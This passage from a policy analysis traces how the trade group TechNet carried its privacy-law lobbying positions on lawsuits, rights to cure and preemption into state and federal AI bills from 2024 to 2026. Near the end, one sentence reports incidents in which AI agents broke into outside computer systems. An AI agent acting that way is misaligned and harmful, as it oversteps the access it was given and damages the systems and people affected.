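In its slides for New Mexico legislators on 23 October 2025, *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, TechNet also argued that the consumer rights in state privacy laws already "apply to AI system outputs". The slides list the rights to know, correct and delete personal data, and to opt out of targeted advertising, data sales and profiling used for significant decisions. New Mexico had no comprehensive privacy law, so its residents had none of these rights under state law.

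The claim is partly true where such a law exists. Suppose a large landlord in Virginia uses software to score rental applicants. An applicant could ask to see the data, correct a wrong income figure and opt out of the scoring. The landlord would also have to assess the risks of the profiling if it might foreseeably treat people unfairly. But the applicant would first have to find out about the scoring, and Virginia's act gives no right to have a refusal explained or reviewed by a person. It also excludes job applicants and employees, so it doesn't cover hiring software.

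Many AI harms don't depend on a company's use of the victim's data. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, a right to delete personal data doesn't help the victim. Privacy laws also don't require developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to protect the model from theft.

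TechNet's principles are also narrower than its slides. In the 2025 and 2026 editions, TechNet supports opt-outs from data sales and targeted advertising but doesn't mention an opt-out from profiling, the one that matters most for automated decisions. In the AI chapter, it asks states not to impose opt-outs that "conflict with practical realities".

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy law, the CPRA, did extend to AI. It required the state's new privacy agency to write rules on people's rights to opt out of automated decision-making and to get information about it. The agency's draft rules extended well beyond hiring and lending to cover advertising and the training of AI systems.

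On 13 January 2025, a coalition of business groups asked the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) to withdraw the draft and leave AI rules to the Legislature and the governor. They cited the agency's estimate that the regulations would affect more than 52,000 businesses and cost $3.5 billion. That sum also covered cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, so it overstates the cost of the AI rules. In *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Jung (2025) complained that the agency was trying to "shoehorn" AI rules into a privacy law.

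These critics wanted to keep AI regulation out of privacy law, while TechNet was telling states that privacy law already covered AI. These positions are hard to reconcile, but TechNet did not sign the coalition's letter, so the inconsistency is more in the industry's lobbying as a whole than in TechNet's own.

The agency then cut the draft substantially. BSA, the software association, listed the changes in its June comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency:

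- The agency deleted the definition of artificial intelligence.
- It limited the rules to technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it.
- It required notices and answers to access requests only for significant decisions.
- It required risk assessments for fewer kinds of AI training.

Under the narrower definition, an employer could avoid the rules if a manager considered the software's score but really made the decision. TechNet's principles would narrow the rules further, to decisions "based solely" on automation.

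TechNet's part in these cuts is unclear, and the agency was under pressure from several groups and officials. Mactaggart, by then a member of its board, thought the draft exceeded the intent of the law. Governor Newsom told the agency in April not to go beyond Proposition 24, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025). Labour and consumer groups called the revised rules a significant retreat, as National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations* reports.

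The board approved the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under The Microscope* (2025). They took effect in January 2026, but companies already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on its use.

In spring 2026, the agency asked for views on further rules about privacy notices and employees' data. TechNet urged it to wait while companies caught up with the previous rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Tech Firms Oppose California Employee Data Privacy Rules*. Business groups had made much the same complaint about the CPRA in 2020.

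### A general opposition to lawsuits

The chapters may be similar simply because business groups oppose private lawsuits in almost any field. In its 2026 principles, TechNet rejects them for data breaches, repairs to electronic products, biometrics and children's safety as well as for privacy and AI. In the biometrics section, it also wants to limit damages to actual economic harm. In its *Federal Policy Principles 2025* (2025), TechNet defends arbitration agreements, which its lobbyist had tried to protect in California in 2018.

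In its 2022 principles, TechNet opposed private lawsuits over privacy, data breaches and AI, but did not mention such lawsuits in its sections on repair and facial recognition. A year later, it added the objection to those two sections, along with a new section on children. It is unclear from these dates whether TechNet was extending its privacy position to other subjects or writing down an objection it had always held.

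Before Virginia passed its law, the US Chamber of Commerce's legal institute published a similar list in *Mapping a Privacy Path* (Brown and Scott, 2019). The paper advised states to rule out private suits, give companies time to cure violations, offer safe harbours, cap damages and penalties, and make the attorney general the only enforcer. It described these as procedural protections, separate from the substance of privacy policy, and traced the cure period to contract law, giving examples from warranty law and a Minnesota civil-rights statute.

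This is good evidence that the terms on litigation did not originate with TechNet or with privacy law. But TechNet spent years pressing for them in privacy campaigns in state after state, so its lobbyists had the arguments ready when AI bills arrived. General opposition to lawsuits also can't explain why TechNet wants privacy laws to come first, or why it reused its sentence about a federal privacy standard when it wrote about AI.

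## TechNet's positions on AI bills, 2024 to 2026

The four state AI bills in the table met TechNet's two firmest demands on privacy: enforcement by the attorney general and no lawsuits by individuals. TechNet still asked for a veto of one, sought major changes to two others, and stayed neutral only on the Texas bill.

| Bill | Enforcer | Lawsuits by the public | Right to cure | TechNet's position | Outcome |
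|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Attorney general | None | None, but a defence for some companies that find and fix their own violations | Wanted changes and a delay | Signed May 2024, postponed in 2025, blocked in court in April 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Attorney general | None | None | Opposed | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Texas HB 149 | Attorney general | None | 60 days | Neutral | In force since January 2026 |
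| California SB 53 | Attorney general | None | None | Opposed unless amended | Became law in September 2025 |

The column on lawsuits leaves out whistleblowers, who had separate remedies under the two California bills.

### Colorado's SB 24-205

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024. It aimed to stop AI from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to document what they did and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. People could appeal decisions that went against them, with human review if feasible.

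A week later, in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), TechNet and 15 other groups told Polis that the bill was "not ready for implementation" and asked for a task force to rework it before it took effect in 2026. TechNet had responded to California's privacy law in much the same way. The signatories also objected to the attorney general's "broad rulemaking authority", as TechNet had recently done in New Jersey.

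The signatories warned that Colorado would become an "outlier". Colorado and Connecticut had tried to avoid that by moving similar bills at the same time, so that companies would not face a patchwork of state laws. The signatories called this a "valiant attempt" but complained that people in Colorado had to watch Connecticut's amendments to see how their own bill would change. Connecticut's bill then failed after the state's governor threatened a veto, leaving Colorado to act alone. Some state has to be first to pass any new kind of law, and a demand for interoperability always counts against that state.

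In October, TechNet (2024) told Colorado's AI task force that it wanted the right to cure "reinstated", which implies that an earlier draft had one. It also wanted the "backdoor PRA" (private right of action) removed. The act expressly ruled out private lawsuits, but it classed violations as deceptive trade practices, over which Coloradans can normally sue. TechNet was probably worried that lawyers would use that classification to bring private lawsuits anyway.

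Both requests came directly from its privacy lobbying, but they took up only one bullet point near the end of the presentation. TechNet gave more space to the act's substance. It wanted narrower definitions of a high-risk system, of a "consequential decision" and of how large a part the software must play in such a decision. It also called the right of appeal "untenable in its current form" and had asked legislators to remove it. That right went beyond the Virginia model, which doesn't include one.

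TechNet also wanted Colorado's new definitions to be good enough "for other states to look to", and it had reason to expect that some would copy them. It counted 465 state AI bills in 2024, up 588 percent, which implies about 68 the year before.

Representative Manny Rutinel, a House sponsor, defended the law for setting "reasonable standards for transparency and accountability in AI" in Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024). But in June 2024 Robert Rodriguez, the main Senate sponsor, joined Polis and the attorney general in proposing revisions, including one that would have turned the right of appeal into a right to complain to the attorney general. The three were also open to a delay and accepted the patchwork argument. TechNet didn't have to persuade Polis of that argument, because he had raised the same concern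 when he signed the bill, according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

The legislature later postponed the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law that April, before it took effect. Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case against the state. Colorado's attorney general, who alone could enforce the law, agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and within three days the court had blocked enforcement completely. Legislators then advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected Polis to sign.

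### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered frontier models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have had to take reasonable measures to prevent it from causing critical harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) puts the maximum penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for repeat offences.

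TechNet opposed the bill from the start. It signed a letter to the state Senate on 26 March 2024 with CalChamber (2024) and six other associations, and in September it joined a letter requesting a veto. The signatories did not mention private lawsuits or ask for a right to cure in either letter. They complained about the size of the penalties but objected mainly to what developers would have to do.

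The March version of the bill required a developer to establish that a model was safe before training it. TechNet was clearly right to object to this, because a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Wiener later changed the bill so that developers would assess a model's dangers before releasing it.

The dispute over liability was harder to settle. In the veto request, CalChamber (2024), TechNet and the other signatories objected that a developer could be liable if a stranger retrained its model on weapons data. They compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that no one would ever build a dangerous car around the engine. They exaggerated, because the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The signatories acknowledged this elsewhere in the letter when they complained that "reasonable care" was too vague. Their objection is stronger for open models, because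 anyone can download and alter them and the developer can't monitor every copy.

Wiener dismissed such complaints, telling Fortune (2024) that SB 1047 was "a light touch, basic safety bill". He also argued that California had to act because Congress had failed to, as it had on privacy. The signatories replied that the two cases were "not nearly the same", because AI safety was a global issue and the federal government was already working on it. TechNet was now contrasting AI with privacy, after years of asking states to wait for Congress on privacy too. The federal work the signatories cited depended heavily on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked four months after their reply.

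Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He agreed with the coalition that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, but rejected its argument against a California-only approach. He wrote that such an approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

SB 1047 shows the limits of privacy law as a template for TechNet's AI lobbying. On privacy, TechNet could accept a list of duties like Virginia's if it found the enforcement terms acceptable. It wanted SB 1047 defeated even though the bill met its main enforcement terms, because the bill included duties that have no counterpart in a privacy statute, such as being responsible for what other people do with a product or being able to shut it down.

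### Texas's HB 149

TechNet told New Mexico legislators in October 2025 that it had been "ultimately neutral" on HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, with "outstanding feedback for clarity".

HB 149's enforcement provisions include nearly everything TechNet seeks in its state principles. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving a company 60 days to fix the violation. The law presumes that a company took reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. Companies also have a defence if they follow NIST's AI guidance or if someone else misused the system.

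HB 149's provisions are just as mild. It mainly bans building or using AI intending to cause particular harms, such as encouraging suicide, producing child sexual abuse material or discriminating illegally. Some of its bans, including the one on scoring citizens' social behaviour, apply only to government. The bill also sets up an advisory council and a "sandbox" in which companies can test systems under relaxed rules.

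Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, although nobody designed it to. In Texas, the attorney general would have to prove that someone intended to discriminate, and unequal results alone would not be enough. Under Colorado's original law, the landlord could have been liable for not taking reasonable care to prevent the unequal results.

Texas's bill was the only one of the four with a full right to cure and the only one without broad duties of care or disclosure for private companies, so its text alone can't show which of these mattered more to TechNet. TechNet's objections to the other three bills suggest that the lack of these duties mattered more, since TechNet never asked for a right to cure in the SB 1047 letters.

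### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier models. Their report became the basis for Wiener's SB 53, a much narrower bill that relies on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

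This time TechNet was willing to negotiate, and took an "oppose unless amended" position in a joint letter with CalChamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted much of the letter in its analysis of 11 September 2025. Four of the five complaints were about the bill's substance.

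The first objection was that the bill based its requirements on a developer's size rather than a model's risk. The signatories noted that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a powerful model, and that the governor's own experts had warned against thresholds based on company size. This was an unusual argument for TechNet, which normally says that regulation hurts small companies most. It also overstated how lightly the bill treated smaller companies, which still had to publish a basic report and disclose incidents if they trained frontier models.

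The signatories also wanted the bill to say that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. Responsibility for such models had been one of their main objections to SB 1047. They asked for better protection of trade secrets, and they thought existing law was enough to protect whistleblowers. But Newsom's experts had pointed out that a company can break its own safety policy and create a serious danger without breaking any law.

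The fifth complaint came from the privacy template. The signatories called the $1 million penalty excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for "at least a 60 day right to cure". But $1 million was the maximum, and the penalty depended on how serious the violation was.

A right to cure would also have worked badly for incident reports, which are useful only if they arrive quickly. A company that discovered an incident on 1 March would have to report it by 16 March. If it missed that deadline and the attorney general found out the next day, it could file as late as mid-May without a penalty. A right to cure makes more sense for a violation such as a missing web page.

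Legislators had already cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and removed the attorney general's power to use regulations to change which developers the law covered. The committee says they did this to address opponents' concerns, but it does not name the opponents. For comparison, New York's legislature had set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, in its frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act.

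Anthropic, now a TechNet member, supported SB 53. It agreed that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but argued that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said the bill mostly required what leading developers already did, and that without the bill, competition might push them to cut back on safety and disclosure. Wiener said the bill would show that "safety does not stifle success". The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The bill Newsom signed did not include the right to cure.

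### The patchwork argument in Congress

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In an undated statement, apparently from the final negotiations, TechNet praised Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn for agreeing on a "pause" in state laws on AI model development. Moore said the pause would give Congress the chance to write a national framework. The agreement collapsed, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ten-year moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

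TechNet's support for the moratorium went further than its position on privacy. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without setting a federal standard, whereas the federal privacy law TechNet wanted would have replaced state protections with new ones.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The task force later joined the case against Colorado. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. In a letter the month before, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, had called the plan in a leaked draft a "troubling attempt to weaponize preemption doctrine" (Matsui, 2025). TechNet welcomed the order. Moore said states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, "creating a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements".

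Moore had made the same kind of argument about privacy in April 2024, when TechNet (2024) counted 211 comprehensive privacy bills since 2018 and 18 state laws. Only the laws create requirements, however, and most bills do not pass. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed, or about one in nine. TechNet also warns on its policy page *Artificial Intelligence* that differences among AI laws could become worse than "the current patchwork of state privacy laws", and it asks for federal preemption.

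TechNet's arguments on privacy and AI differ in two important ways. When House Republicans introduced privacy legislation in April 2026, TechNet praised the idea of a "consensus model" based on what was working in 22 states. It had no such set of state AI laws to recommend, and was asking Congress to step in before one could develop. Lawsuits were also central to its case for a federal privacy law. Moore said in June 2024 that such a law should be one that "mitigates abusive lawsuits" (TechNet, 2024), but did not mention lawsuits when welcoming the executive order on AI.

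TechNet's *Get the Facts* tries to reassure people worried about losing state protections by saying that well-designed AI preemption would leave states free to enforce laws on privacy, discrimination and child safety. That may be true of an AI bill alone, but TechNet is also asking Congress to override state privacy laws through a separate bill. If both bills passed, states would lose much of the power over privacy that TechNet says they would keep.

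### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). TechNet said the draft should help Congress move towards "clear national rules" and avoid a patchwork. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, the consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" and said that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections of its own.

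In July, the same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that TechNet's coalition had attacked in SB 1047 as both too broad and too narrow. Under the bill, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. TechNet responded that the country needed "a federal framework for evaluating national security risks" and called the June draft "a constructive starting point". This is consistent with its 2024 statement to California that frontier safety was a job for the federal government.

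The debate then moved away from TechNet's position. After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, safety and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They also wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and told Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

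*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged that month to slow their development of AI, but Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan announced that a revised FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws stand ("floor preemption").

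A federal law that let states set stricter rules would give TechNet much less than it wants. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, a state could still demand a report within 72 hours, as New York's legislature did in the RAISE Act. A company operating nationally would have to meet the strictest deadline. TechNet does not seem to have said publicly whether it would accept such a law, and its July statement appears to be its latest on frontier AI legislation.
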